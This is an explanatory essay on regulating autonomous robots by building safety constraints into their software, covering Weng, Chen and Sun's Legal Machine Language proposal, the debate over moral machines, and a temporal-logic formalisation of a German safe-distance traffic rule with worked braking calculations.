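# Regulating autonomous robots through their software, without moral reasoning by the robot

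## What the proposal says and where it came from

An autonomous robot uses sensor data to choose its own movements during a task, without a person steering it from moment to moment. Examples include driverless taxis, hospital delivery carts and some home-care machines. Most law about such machines regulates the people who make, own or operate them. Under the software approach, engineers instead write limits into the robot's control program so that it does not carry out forbidden actions.

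Legal rules use words such as "harm" and "reasonable", which people apply with a judgement that robots may lack. In 2009 three researchers from Taiwan, Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun, proposed a way around this problem in *Toward the Human–Robot Co-Existence Society*, an article in the International Journal of Social Robotics. They argued that a robot's code can regulate it if people can "define, formalize, and implement safety action" without requiring the robot to reason morally. Moral reasoning means working out for oneself, from values or principles, what is right in a case. Applying a limit that people have already set is supposed to be different, though that is open to dispute.

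### Robots outside the fence

The proposal grew out of a worry that factory safety rules would not work for more autonomous robots. Industrial robots work in isolation, often behind a fence, and much of their safety comes from that separation. Weng, Chen and Sun (2007), in *The Legal Crisis of Next Generation Robots*, a paper for a conference on AI and law at Stanford, argued that this would stop working once robots moved from "action intelligence" to "autonomous intelligence", meaning the ability to adapt to complex surroundings and interact with people. Planners in Japan and South Korea expected such machines to live among humans by about 2030. A home-care robot has to touch the person it looks after, so the protection a fence would give has to come from the robot's own behaviour.

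They call that protection Safety Intelligence, a set of restrictions on a robot's AI whose sole purpose is to keep its actions within safety limits. It does not make the robot kind, fair or useful, so a robot could satisfy it completely and still be rude to its owner or do its chores badly.

The three also wanted a new legal category for these machines, a "third existence" between living beings and ordinary objects. They thought this would make it easier to divide responsibility after an accident than treating robots as property, as the law does now. The category has little bearing on whether code can regulate robots, so one could accept either idea without the other.

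### Lessig's four regulators

The idea that code can regulate behaviour comes from Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, who had presented it in Taipei eleven years earlier. In *The Laws of Cyberspace*, Lessig (1998) defined a regulator as anything that constrains behaviour and identified four kinds. Law constrains through the threat of punishment after the fact, so people who fail to pay their taxes may go to jail. Social norms constrain through a community's expectations, which is why an audience sits quietly through a lecture. Markets constrain through price. Architecture constrains through the way the world is, whether nature or other people made it that way. For example, nobody can see through a wall, and a library without a ramp keeps out visitors in wheelchairs.

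Online, the counterpart of architecture is code, the software and hardware that make up the network. If a site requires a password, the page won't open for a visitor without one, so no threat is needed. Lessig stressed that users, except for hackers, do not choose whether to obey this kind of constraint.

One of his examples compares network access at two universities. At the University of Chicago, anyone could connect a computer to the network anonymously, because the provost had decided that the university should protect speech as strongly as the First Amendment does. At Harvard, users had to register their machines first, and the university could trace what each machine did. Both networks used the same internet protocols. In both places an administrator made a value judgement, technicians turned it into a design, and the equipment applied it without any moral reasoning. Weng, Chen and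 Sun want roughly this division of labour for robots.

Law can also regulate behavior by setting requirements for code. Lessig pointed to a 1997 FBI proposal that would have required makers of encryption products to build in access for government agents. A legislature could similarly require the software of every care robot to limit the robot's force, in addition to fining the owner of a robot that breaks somebody's wrist.

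Another of his cases shows where regulation by code can fail. A shopkeeper can refuse to sell pornography to a child because a child at the counter cannot easily pass for an adult. An internet seller in 1995 could not tell whether a buyer was a child, and so could not apply the same law. However well drafted, a rule has no effect if the system does not supply the facts it depends on. This is a serious problem for robots, because their information comes from cameras and other sensors that are prone to error.

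Lessig meant most of this as a warning. He called code an emerging sovereign and wanted checks on it like those that constitutions place on governments. Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, again described the code that regulates the online world as a threat to liberty, which people miss because they watch only the state. Weng and colleagues use the same mechanism constructively. The worry is weaker when code constrains a machine, which has no liberty to lose, but it doesn't go away. A care robot that refuses to open the front door at night also constrains the resident, who probably had no say in the code.

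### From the user to the robot

Applying Lessig's idea to robots changes who is constrained. When a rental scooter slows itself in a pedestrian zone, its software regulates the rider, who has plans of her own and may look for a way around the limit. A delivery robot in the same zone has no rider, so the code that limits its speed constrains the robot itself, and that code is part of the same software that determines where the robot goes.

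The Hungarian legal scholar Zsolt Ződi drew the strongest conclusion from this in *What Will Robot Laws Look Like?* (2019), arguing that code is the only one of Lessig's four regulators that can control a robot; law, custom and the market cannot. Even a trading program responds to prices only because its code makes it do so. He is right about the machine, but the other three still regulate robots indirectly, by acting on the people who write, buy and inspect the code.

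Ződi also describes code as a causal relationship fixed in advance, in which the difference between what is and what ought to be disappears. A driver can ignore a speed limit sign, but a working speed limiter prevents her from speeding. This makes the approach attractive, but it also rules out reasonable exceptions that nobody anticipated. A driver will cross a solid white line to get round a cyclist who has fallen in the road, and most courts would excuse her, but the robot will stay behind the line unless someone has planned for that situation.

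Many AI systems train themselves, and Ződi notes that their behaviour can surprise even their programmers. In such a system, a limit that an engineer writes by hand has to be able to override the parts of the program that nobody wrote line by line. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin gave this job to a separate "governor" in his designs for military robots.

### Open texture and Legal Machine Language

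Lawyers have long known that rules written in ordinary words are unclear in some cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but whether it covers roller skates or a toy car is unclear. Hart called this feature of language open texture. A word has a core of settled meaning and a fringe where its application is uncertain, and no drafter can remove the fringe by adding more words, because the new words have fringes too.

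Weng and colleagues extended the term "open texture" from words to situations. They use "Open-Texture Risk" for the danger that arises when a robot with some autonomy meets people in surroundings that nobody has arranged for it. Because the designers cannot list every case, the robot will sooner or later meet one in which its instructions don't make clear what to do.

*Robo-ethics paper and Open-Texture Risk*, the Foresight Institute's reply to the 2009 article, argues that any formal system needs some common-sense way to fill the gaps between its rules. In its example, two men drink coffee at a lunch counter. The first leaves a dime for the waitress and goes. The second slides the dime over to his own place with a fingertip, pays for his coffee and leaves. The waitress still gets her dime, the second man never picked it up, and he had no legal duty to tip, yet nearly everybody feels that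 he stole something. The reply objects that filling such gaps is the hard problem of AI itself, so a proposal for robot safety cannot simply assume a solution.

Weng, Chen and Sun (2008) hoped to avoid the problem by keeping ordinary language out of the robot altogether. Their Legal Machine Language, described in *Safety Intelligence and Legal Machine Language*, would state legal rules as code that a robot can follow without interpreting human legal language. It would use non-verbal information from the robot's sensors and actuators (the motors and other parts that move it). They compare the mechanism to a nervous reflex, the kind that pulls a person's hand off a hot stove before they have thought about it.

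Ződi illustrates such a translation with a road sign that warns of falling rocks. To a human driver the sign means "be careful", but a driverless car already scans the road continuously, so an instruction to scan it more carefully changes nothing. An instruction to slow to 30 km/h within two seconds does change how the car drives. It refers only to quantities that the car can measure and control, and it leaves nothing to interpret.

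Somebody still had to decide that the sign requires 30 km/h, so the person who wrote the rule now deals with the open texture instead of the robot on the road. That person has more time and can ask for advice, but cannot see the particular rocks. Whether this is a good trade depends on the subject. It looks poor for the dime, because a rule against moving any coin that another person has put down would prevent the theft but also stop a robot waiter from clearing the table. It looks much better for bodily safety, since force, speed and distance are measurable and account for a good part of what makes a moving machine dangerous. Without the condition's restriction to "safety action", the Foresight Institute's objection would therefore be close to decisive.

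### Asimov's laws, and where a robot's values come from

The best-known laws for robots are the ones Isaac Asimov invented for his stories in the 1940s. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. Weng, Chen and Sun consider these laws a poor basis for safety and raise three objections.

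One objection to Asimov's laws is that they rely on ordinary words, and "harm" has as much open texture as "vehicle". A surgeon, for example, injures a patient in order to cure him, and the word alone doesn't settle whether that counts as harm. A second objection is that a robot applying the laws would have to recognise harm in all its forms and weigh one person's against another's. That would make it a moral agent, and the three doubt that Asimov's model could ever support an artificial moral agency that keeps people safe. The third objection is legal. Asimov wrote the laws for literary purposes, and as Chen pointed out in 2009, their ambiguity leaves it unclear what developers, owners and governments are each responsible for. A manufacturer could therefore comply with "do no harm" on paper without knowing what to build.

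These objections rest on a distinction between two sources of artificial ethics. In what the authors call Type 1, people program human norms into the machine, while in Type 2 the robot generates its own values. Legal Machine Language belongs to Type 1. Asimov's laws are harder to classify than they look. People wrote them, which suggests Type 1, but human authorship matters less if the robot has to supply much of the content by deciding for itself what counts as "harm".

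The proposal includes a ban on "human-based intelligence" in robots, meaning higher cognitive abilities such as abstract thought, on the grounds that robotics set out to make useful tools and has no need of imitation people. Weng also asked whether a robot that could interpret human law exactly ought to have legal status and rights, and preferred to keep robots at a distance from the human legal system. The ban protects the rest of the scheme because a machine that forms its own abstract concepts can also interpret rules in its own way, so limits that people set in advance no longer determine what it does. The ban would be hard to draft as legislation because there is no agreed definition of human intelligence, and it would therefore suffer badly from open texture itself.

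Flocking birds are the proposal's example of how orderly conduct does not require moral thought. They stay together and avoid collisions because each bird responds to its neighbours, without consulting a law or reasoning about its duties.

The flock analogy shows that creatures can move safely in a crowd using only simple responses. It is less useful as a guide to law. Spacing is the easiest part of safety to express as a response to neighbours, and the animals in a flock all respond in much the same way, whereas a robot in a corridor shares the space with toddlers, wheelchair users and people looking at their phones. Rules for robots, unlike those of a flock, also have to be justified to anyone who gets hurt.

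### What the proposal leaves undone

Weng, Chen and Sun give no syntax or vocabulary for Legal Machine Language, no algorithm for checking an action against a rule, and no test on a real or simulated robot. Their 2008 chapter leaves roboticists to design the reflex system and legal scholars to define its safety content. *Safety Intelligence and Legal Machine Language* (Weng, Chen and Sun, 2019), a new version of the chapter, still leaves both jobs undone. It is fairest to read the proposal as a conditional claim that code can regulate the robot if people can complete certain tasks. Weng, Chen and Sun have not shown that people can complete them.

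Weng's later work focuses on how robots are designed. *Introduction to the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction* (Barfield, Weng and Pagallo, 2024) proposes building legal safeguards into robots to protect privacy, so that users can see and control what data the machine processes. *Ethical Design and Standardization for Robot Governance* (Weng, 2024), in the same handbook, argues for flexible, non-binding ethics standards that developers follow while they build. Weng now chairs a working group on such a standard for social robots at the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, under the heading "Compliance by Design". This programme is more modest and more practicable than a legal language for machines, but a standard for the design process does not by itself determine what a robot does when someone steps in front of it.

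The original condition still has to hold for that, and its three verbs involve a longer list of tasks. Suppose a hospital wants its delivery cart to give way to patients in the corridors. The builder and whoever has authority over the rule must together do the following. The condition fails if any of these tasks requires the cart to work out for itself what would be right.

1. Choose a rule that people can settle beforehand. "Give way to patients" is a candidate. "Use your judgement in an emergency" is not.
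2. Write it as a formal constraint, a statement in mathematics or logic that a program can check. Giving way might become: speed is zero whenever a person is within 1.5 metres of the cart's path.
3. Build the constraint into the software at a point where it can stop the motors, whatever the rest of the program proposes.
4. Link "person" and "path" to what the cart's sensors report, including the patient who is lying on the floor.
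5. Work out how early the cart must react, and pick a safe response. Stopping dead is usually right, but a cart that stops in a doorway can block a resuscitation team.
6. Rank the rule against others that may conflict with it, such as an order to keep fire doors clear.
7. Check in daily service that the cart really does give way.
8. Settle who had the authority to choose 1.5 metres, and who answers for it if the distance was too short.

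## Choosing rules that need no moral judgement from the robot

A team building an autonomous hospital cart starts with many possible rules from traffic law, hospital policy and ordinary good manners. Most of these rules are meant for people, who usually understand a rule's purpose and bend it when they must. The team has to find the rules that the cart can apply exactly as stated, and it can rewrite some of the others so that the cart can apply them too.

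### Rules and standards

The legal distinction between rules and standards largely separates requirements that a robot can follow without moral judgement from those that it can't. A rule, in this narrow sense, has its content fixed before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 30 km/h. A standard names a quality, such as "reasonable speed" or "due care", and a court decides afterwards what it required in the circumstances. Rules take more effort to write than standards but less to apply, because nobody has to weigh the circumstances of each dispute afresh. However, a rule can fit some cases poorly. A 30 km/h limit forbids driving at 31 km/h on an empty street at dawn but allows driving at 29 km/h past a crowd of children.

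The United States Supreme Court tried to turn a standard of care into a rule in a 1927 case about a driver killed at a railway crossing. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out to look. Seven years later, the court heard the case of a man who had stayed in his truck. Justice Benjamin Cardozo limited the rule because getting out is often futile and sometimes dangerous. A train can arrive while the driver is walking back to his seat. The court sent the question of whether the man had been careful back to a jury.

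A robot could follow a version of Holmes's rule, but it could follow Cardozo's standard only if someone converted the standard back into rules that specified the futile and dangerous cases.

### Five questions for a candidate rule

A rule is ready for a robot if the builder can answer yes to five questions.

1. Can the robot's sensors establish the facts on which the rule depends?
2. Do people agree about its core cases?
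3. Can somebody list its exceptions?
4. Is there a response that is safe whenever the rule applies?
5. Have people already weighed the interests that the rule affects?

Lessig's internet seller failed on the question about facts, because the seller could not see that a buyer was a child. People need to agree only on the core cases, since open texture guarantees some dispute at the fringe. Such agreement is more common than philosophers' disagreements suggest. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan point to broad though not universal consensus on the rules of war and the principles of medical ethics. They favour moral machines, so they are not citing this consensus to argue for simple rules.

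Exceptions cause more trouble. Nallur (2020) observes in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that the designer of a rule-based system must choose its rules beforehand, and that the system copes badly with situations the designer did not foresee. In practice, the builder decides which exceptions to list, and the robot applies the rule in every other case. That is tolerable only if the omitted exceptions are rare or the robot's response to them does little damage, so how complete the list must be depends on how safe those responses are.

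Stopping can harm people, even though it is the obvious safe response for many robots. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 systems, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) note that a decision not to act also has a moral side, and they draw a comparison with the difference between active and passive euthanasia. A builder who chooses stopping as the fallback has to check whom it could harm.

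The last question helps identify rules that look factual but are not. For example, the laws of war forbid an attack whose harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Nallur judged that no known software governor could make the inference this rule requires. Better sensors would not solve the problem, because a person must first supply a common unit for comparing the harm with the advantage.

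### Four rules put to the test

| Question | Speed limit of 30 km/h | "Keep a safe distance" | "Drive with due care" | "Do not injure a person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from sensors? | Yes: speed, position, posted limit | Mostly: gap and speeds, but not how hard the car ahead will brake | Only in part | Contact and force, yes; consent and medical purpose, no |
| Agreement on core cases? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for gross carelessness | Yes: surgery is not assault |
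| Exceptions listable? | Yes, once somebody closes the list | Mostly: parking, queues, cars that cut in | No | Not for a general-purpose robot |
| Safe response? | Slow down smoothly | Usually ease off | None that fits every case | None: stopping halfway through an operation can kill |
| Interests already weighed? | Yes, by the authority that set the limit | Only after somebody fixes the numbers | No, courts do it afterwards | Only in part |
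| Result | Passes | Passes once it has numbers | Fails as a whole | Fails unless the robot has one narrow job |

A speed limit needs no moral judgement from the robot because a public body has already made that judgement. When a council lowers a limit from 50 to 30 km/h, a car travelling at the limit takes 48 seconds longer to cover a kilometre and has 64 per cent less kinetic energy. Councillors compared the delay with the injuries, and the robot follows the limit they set. Some cases remain, such as a passenger who is bleeding on the back seat. The builder can decide that case in advance too, for instance by having the car call an ambulance and keep to the limit. Some people will disagree with the decision, but the car does not have to make it. The speed limit is not sufficient on its own, because a car that obeyed no other rule would drive at 30 km/h in thick fog.

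"Keep a safe distance" is worded like a standard, but its main requirement is physical. A vehicle must have enough room to stop if the one in front brakes. To apply the rule, somebody must assume a reaction time and a worst case for how hard the vehicle in front brakes. More pessimistic assumptions prevent more collisions, but the larger gaps leave room for fewer cars on the road and encourage other drivers to cut in. Road engineers weigh interests like these fairly routinely. Once they have chosen the assumptions, applying the rule takes only arithmetic, which the next section sets out.

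A builder cannot program "drive with due care" as it stands, but can derive specific rules from it. One rule might be to drive slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road the sensors can detect, and another to slow down beside parked cars whose doors may open. Each rule can pass the five questions. Together the rules will still not amount to due care, for the reason Cardozo gave about level crossings, and a court can still apply the whole standard to the company that wrote them.

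The rule against injury is the hardest. Pagallo, in *Even Angels Need the Rules*, quotes the philosopher Keith Abney's comparison of a surgical robot that carves open someone's chest with a faulty robotic bandsaw that does the same. Force sensors and cameras might report much the same event in both cases. The two cases differ in the patient's consent, the diagnosis and the machine's intended job. Abney concluded that people should judge a robot by whether it functions properly in its role.

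For a builder, this suggests fixing the robot's role and then rewriting the rule. A surgical robot could have the rule that its blade moves only inside a region the surgeon has marked on the scan, and only during an operation the surgeon has authorised, and that at any fault the robot holds still and returns control. The rule no longer needs the word "injure", because the surgeon and patient have already decided that the cut is treatment, and the robot checks the blade's position and the surgeon's authorisation. Adam Poulsen, a researcher on care robots, reaches a similar view in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), where eight researchers argue their positions separately. Poulsen favours ethical decision-making in some care robots but wants a surgical robot to be safe purely by design, because making its own ethical decision during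 an operation could harm the patient.

The rules cannot be rewritten this way for a household robot that has to tell a nurse's injection from an attack with a needle, restrain a child at a kerb and hand over kitchen knives. Its role is too varied for anyone to specify in advance which physical contact is permitted.

### Does such a robot reason morally?

The vocabulary for this question comes from the American philosopher James Moor, whose *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) distinguishes four kinds of agent. Ethical impact agents are those whose actions merely have good or bad consequences; even a digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually as safety features. Examples are a cash machine that pays out the right sum and an aircraft system that warns the pilot of approaching ground.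 Explicit ethical agents hold general principles and interpret them to fit the situation, and so act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

The robot that Weng, Chen and Sun describe is an implicit agent. Moor calls the safeguards of such machines "designed reflexes", which is close to the image they had used for their own mechanism. On Moor's reading, Asimov's robots are explicit agents because they consult their laws before they act. This supports the complaint that those laws require a robot that can reason morally.

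The boundary between implicit and explicit agents is less clear than it is in the definitions. Formosa and Ryan imagine a car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, because that maximises total happiness. They class it as a simple explicit agent. But if another company used the same counting routine and justified it by a regulation, the two cars would behave identically. If one is explicit and the other implicit, the difference lies in the designers' reasons or in the labels inside the program.

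A more useful test is whether the robot has any moral question left to decide when it acts. If an engineer with the code and sensor readings can work out the action without forming a moral opinion, the robot is applying a constraint. By this test, the pedestrian-counting car does no moral reasoning, although its rule is morally contentious. A car told to "minimise suffering" and left to work out what suffering is would be doing some moral reasoning. Sandberg (2016) draws a similar distinction in *Law-abiding robots?*, saying that a car that follows programmed traffic rules understands the law in some sense, but only in an unreflective way.

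The 2009 article's example of flocking birds cannot show that following a law takes no moral reasoning, because birds obey no law and nobody has checked their spacing against one. People have to check a robot's conduct against the rule, mostly before the robot leaves the factory.

### The case for leaving moral reasoning out

Some writers think that people should build only implicit agents. Yampolskiy (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, argues that no single ethical code could satisfy everyone, because ethical norms differ between people. He adds that a machine that performed as well morally as humans would also have their lapses. He wants machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding", and quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks a shared law that keeps the peace matters more than agreement on the right values.

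In a later interview with Muehlhauser, *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, Yampolskiy raised two practical worries. People who hand moral oversight to machines may be unable to take it back, and they have no way to punish a machine for judging badly. He would instead treat a robot as a product and ask whether it strictly follows its formal specification. He conceded that this works only for machines that are not fully autonomous. This limit does little to weaken his position, because he thinks fully autonomous machines can never be safe, but safety engineering alone doesn't help anyone who expects such machines to arrive.

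Disagreement about ethics is a weaker argument for rules than it looks. People who dispute the right ethical code for a machine will also dispute the right rule for it, as the example of the speed limit and the bleeding passenger suggests. Formosa and Ryan reply that humans constantly make moral choices despite disagreement. Law still has an advantage, because its procedures, such as votes and appeals, can produce an answer that is binding even while people disagree. A robot's private conclusion isn't binding in this way. Pagallo adds that even perfectly moral robots would need rules to coordinate. For example, cars need a rule about which side of the road to use, because being moral isn't enough to settle it.

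van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, attack the idea that dangerous surroundings call for moral machines. Lawn mowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, and nobody proposes to give either a conscience. The two separate being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in the situation but has no such role, and the same goes for Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and alerts the human operator to signs of a heart attack. If a complex machine is unpredictable, they would restrict where people use it before trying to teach it ethics. They wanted a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics.

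They also relay an argument by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson that robots should remain instruments, and that designers should deliberately avoid making them moral agents, because people will own robots and are responsible for their existence and abilities. Her argument is about keeping responsibility with people, so it would still apply if machines became excellent at ethics. That makes it more durable than doubts about whether anyone can program morality, which have become less convincing since language models began to discuss moral dilemmas fluently.

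### Where fixed rules fall short

Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, a philosopher and a computer scientist who build ethical software, answer that ethics means more than preventing harm. In their contribution to Poulsen and colleagues' paper, they describe a robot looking after a young child who is about to run into the street as a car speeds towards them. The robot pushes the child down, which harms the child but is the best action available. A robot with a flat ban on harmful contact would not intervene.

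A builder could add an exception for this case, with a limit on the force of the push, but new cases will keep arising, and that is harder to deal with. In a 2006 passage quoted by van Wynsberghe and Robbins, Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and Iva Smit argued that systems working in more and more settings will need "ethical subroutines" of their own, because designers can no longer foresee what a complex program will face or do. Wallach and Allen favoured a hybrid method, in which designers write general principles and the machine also learns from many concrete cases.

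Formosa and Ryan list three situations in which they think a merely safe machine falls short: when doing nothing allows harm, when one person's safety conflicts with another's, and when safety conflicts with something else that matters, such as a patient's freedom to refuse medicine. They also require that handing the decision to a human be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable, a condition the critics often leave out.

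Rules written in advance can cover much of this list. Emergency wards sort patients by written triage protocols, so people can decide much of the order of treatment before any patient arrives. For patients who refuse medicine, a doctor could specify how often the robot reminds them and which missed doses it reports, and forbid it to use force. Time pressure is also a weaker objection than it seems, because a car's makers have years to consult people about emergency stops, even though there is no time to consult anyone during one. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the 2019 replies, accepts moral reasoning for future machines with general intelligence, but still thinks that a car facing a choice between victims should simply follow what the law forbids or requires.

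Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman who has been drinking at home and tries to drive away from a violent partner, but the breathalyser in her car keeps the engine from starting. They use the example to show how hard it would be for a machine to judge its user's requests. It is also the best example against fixed rules, because the breathalyser makes no judgement and only applies a rule. That rule does well on most of the five questions: a sensor supplies the fact, nearly everyone agrees that drunk people should not drive, and a parked car is normally safe. It fails on exceptions such as this one, where keeping the car parked leaves the woman in danger.

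Adding "unless the driver is escaping violence" would not fix the rule, because the car cannot detect violence in the house. A car capable of moral reasoning would lack the same information. A button that overrides the lock and alerts the police might work better than either, because it lets the one person who knows the situation decide.

Fabio Fossa, a philosopher who also contributed to the replies, objects to that sort of remedy. A machine that stopped at every moral question to wait for a human would no longer be autonomous, and few people would want it. He argues that if a task requires moral agency from a human, automating it gives the machine a moral role, whether or not anyone intended that. His objection applies to robots that constantly call for help, but it applies less to a cart that does so twice a month, so the builder needs to estimate how often the robot will face situations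 its rules don't cover.

Poulsen describes an autonomous wheelchair that takes a middle course. The chair lets an impatient user take over the steering, out of respect for the user's independence, but if the user is about to hit something, it locks the controls and drives itself. This fixed safety layer always overrides the robot's decisions about the user's values. Poulsen cites a study with 102 participants in which a care robot that adapted to individual values proved acceptable and usable. That result is not evidence that such a robot prevents harm, but the wheelchair's design shows that a builder can allow a robot some moral discretion without relying on it for physical safety.

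The two camps agree more than their titles suggest. The Andersons would keep a human involved where people disagree about the ethics, and would blame a machine's designers for its bad conduct. Formosa and Ryan accept that a toaster need only be safe. The case for fixed rules is strong for a robot with one job in a known building. It weakens as the job expands to include comforting, persuading or looking after someone, because much of that work is noticing what matters to the person.

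### The judgement moves to the designer

Rosas describes an implicit agent as running a program of instructions of the form "if the facts are p, do x". The instructions follow from ethical principles, but only the programmers use those principles, which appear nowhere in the program. An obvious objection is that this approach still relies on moral judgement, made earlier by people rather than by the robot.

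The objection is true, but it doesn't contradict the 2009 claim, which concerned only the robot. It does refute the idea that such a robot is morally neutral, or that its settings are purely technical. Suppose the cart that stops for anyone within 1.5 metres of its path comes that close to forty people on each run. If each stop takes ten seconds, the cart arrives almost seven minutes late. With a margin of half a metre, it might stop for only ten people and arrive less than two minutes late. The smaller margin would then bring someone pain relief five minutes sooner, but the cart would be more likely to clip a patient on crutches. An engineer who picks the margin from a data sheet is still choosing between the interests of those two patients.

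When the designer makes the judgement instead of the robot, the designer can use accident statistics and hear from the people affected, and others can read the decision and correct it. But if the designer makes a mistake, every cart the company sells repeats it.

Writing a judgement down as numbers also makes it vulnerable to coding errors. Nallur describes an experiment in which Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield gave a small humanoid robot a version of Asimov's laws. Software predicted the results of each planned action and attached a penalty to any breach of the laws, the largest for harm to a human and the smallest for damage to the robot. Nallur points out that a slight change in such code, even a typing error that the computer accepts as valid, could reverse the robot's priorities.

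A deeper form of the objection is that no rule applies itself, so someone must always judge whether a case falls under it. The robot settles this by measurement for a rule about speed, and with a detector for a rule about people, using a threshold that someone chose or that emerged from training data. The program still returns an answer in a borderline case, such as a patient under a blanket on a low trolley. The robot does no moral reasoning at that moment, and neither does anyone else unless the builder has arranged for a person to step in. The five questions make such moments rarer by excluding rules whose borderline cases are common or harmful. A later section discusses who should have the authority to make the remaining choices and who is liable when they turn out badly.

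## Writing a legal rule as a formal constraint

Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations (Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung, or StVO) generally requires drivers to leave enough room to stop behind the vehicle ahead, even if it brakes suddenly. It gives no figure for this safe distance. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff (2016) point out in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* that the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many national traffic codes, does not clearly define how large a safe distance is.

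### Facts, condition and duty

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated this rule and eight others for German motorways. They first collected the statute, the convention, court decisions and a legal commentary. They then restated each rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could check it before it was written in symbols. Finally, they defined every fact each rule depends on and combined the definitions into a formula.

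For section 4(1), the facts are the position, lane and speed of the robot car and of every vehicle within range of its sensors. The condition is that another vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and the duty is to keep a gap longer than the safe distance. The sensors may measure these facts incorrectly, which is a separate problem that also arose when researchers tested encoded law on a robot arm.

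Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, divide rules in much the same way, into a premise about the current traffic and a conclusion, and write exceptions into the premise. They also separate codification, which sets out a sentence's logical structure, from concretisation, which gives each term an exact meaning. A lawyer can settle most of the structure of section 4(1) by reading it. The term "safe distance" needs concretisation, and defining it involves most of the disputable choices.

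### The rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, so that a formula can describe change over time. Its simplest common form, linear temporal logic, puts events in order but doesn't measure the time between them. Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024), in *TR2MTL*, consider it unsuitable for traffic rules that involve durations. Metric temporal logic can express these rules because it adds a time interval to an operator, as in "within three seconds".

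With the names shortened, Maierhofer and colleagues' formula for section 4(1) is:

```
G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,3s]( cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in) ) ⟹ safe_distance )
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | At every moment of the drive |
| ∧ | And |
| ¬ | Not |
| O[0,3s] | At some moment in the last three seconds |
| P | At the time step just before |
| ⟹ | If the left side is true, the right side must be true too |

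In words, if another vehicle is ahead in the robot car's lane and did not start cutting in during the last three seconds, the robot car must be at a safe distance from it.

Each name in the formula stands for a calculation. "In front" means that the other vehicle's rear bumper is further along the road than the robot car's front bumper. "Same lane" means that at least one lane contains part of both vehicles, so a lorry straddling a line counts as being in both lanes. A vehicle is cutting in if it occupies more than one lane, including the robot car's, and is heading towards the robot car's side. The inner bracket is true only at the first moment of this manoeuvre, when the vehicle is cutting in but was not one step earlier. The operator O then makes the exemption last for three seconds.

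Without the exemption, any driver who pulled in too close would put the robot car in breach through no fault of its own. The exemption applies only when another vehicle cuts in. If the robot car itself moves into a gap that is too short, the duty applies at once. During the three-second exemption, the formula sets no minimum distance to the vehicle that cut in, so the builder still needs a separate rule against hitting it.

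The hospital cart needs a similar allowance. Its rule was that speed is zero whenever a person is within 1.5 metres of its path. The cart cannot satisfy this when a patient steps out of a doorway, because no brake works instantly. It is better to put the allowance in the condition, as in "if somebody has been in the zone for the whole of the last second, speed is zero". Putting it in the duty, as in "speed is zero at some moment in the next second", sounds nearly the same in English, but it would let the cart keep creeping forward as long as it paused for an instant every second.

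A metric formula is either true or false, so a car ten centimetres too close fails in the same way as one ten metres too close. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describe an alternative, signal temporal logic, which also measures how far a vehicle is from breaking the rule or how badly it has broken it. This helps a program compare several imperfect plans.

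These formulas do not depend on how the vehicle plans its driving. For example, *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses formal traffic rules to screen the manoeuvres that a language model proposes.

### Deriving the gap

A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so it covers *v*²/2*a*. The car behind also travels *v* × *t* during its reaction time *t*, before its brakes start to work. The leader, at speed *u* and braking at rate *b*, covers *u*²/2*b* before it stops, and its rear bumper comes to rest that much further along the road. The car behind therefore stops short of the leader if:

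```
gap > v·t + v²/(2a) − u²/(2b)
```

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The follower takes one second to react and brakes at 6 m/s², while the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower travels 30 m before reacting and 75 m while braking, and the leader stops in 56.25 m, so the gap must be at least 48.75 m. If the leader also brakes at 6 m/s², the braking distances cancel out and 30 m is enough. A robot car following at 40 m would break the law under the first assumption and obey it under the second. The engineer's assumption about the leader's braking therefore determines the gap that section 4(1) requires.

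Maierhofer and colleagues used a reaction time of 0.3 seconds in their tests, with braking at 10 m/s² for the robot car and 10.5 m/s² for the others. At 30 m/s, these values require a gap of about 11 m. A common rule of thumb for German drivers, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 54 m. A computer reacts faster than a person, but braking at 10 m/s² requires good tyres and a dry road. If worn tyres limit the robot car to 8 m/s², the gap it needs doubles to about 22 m.

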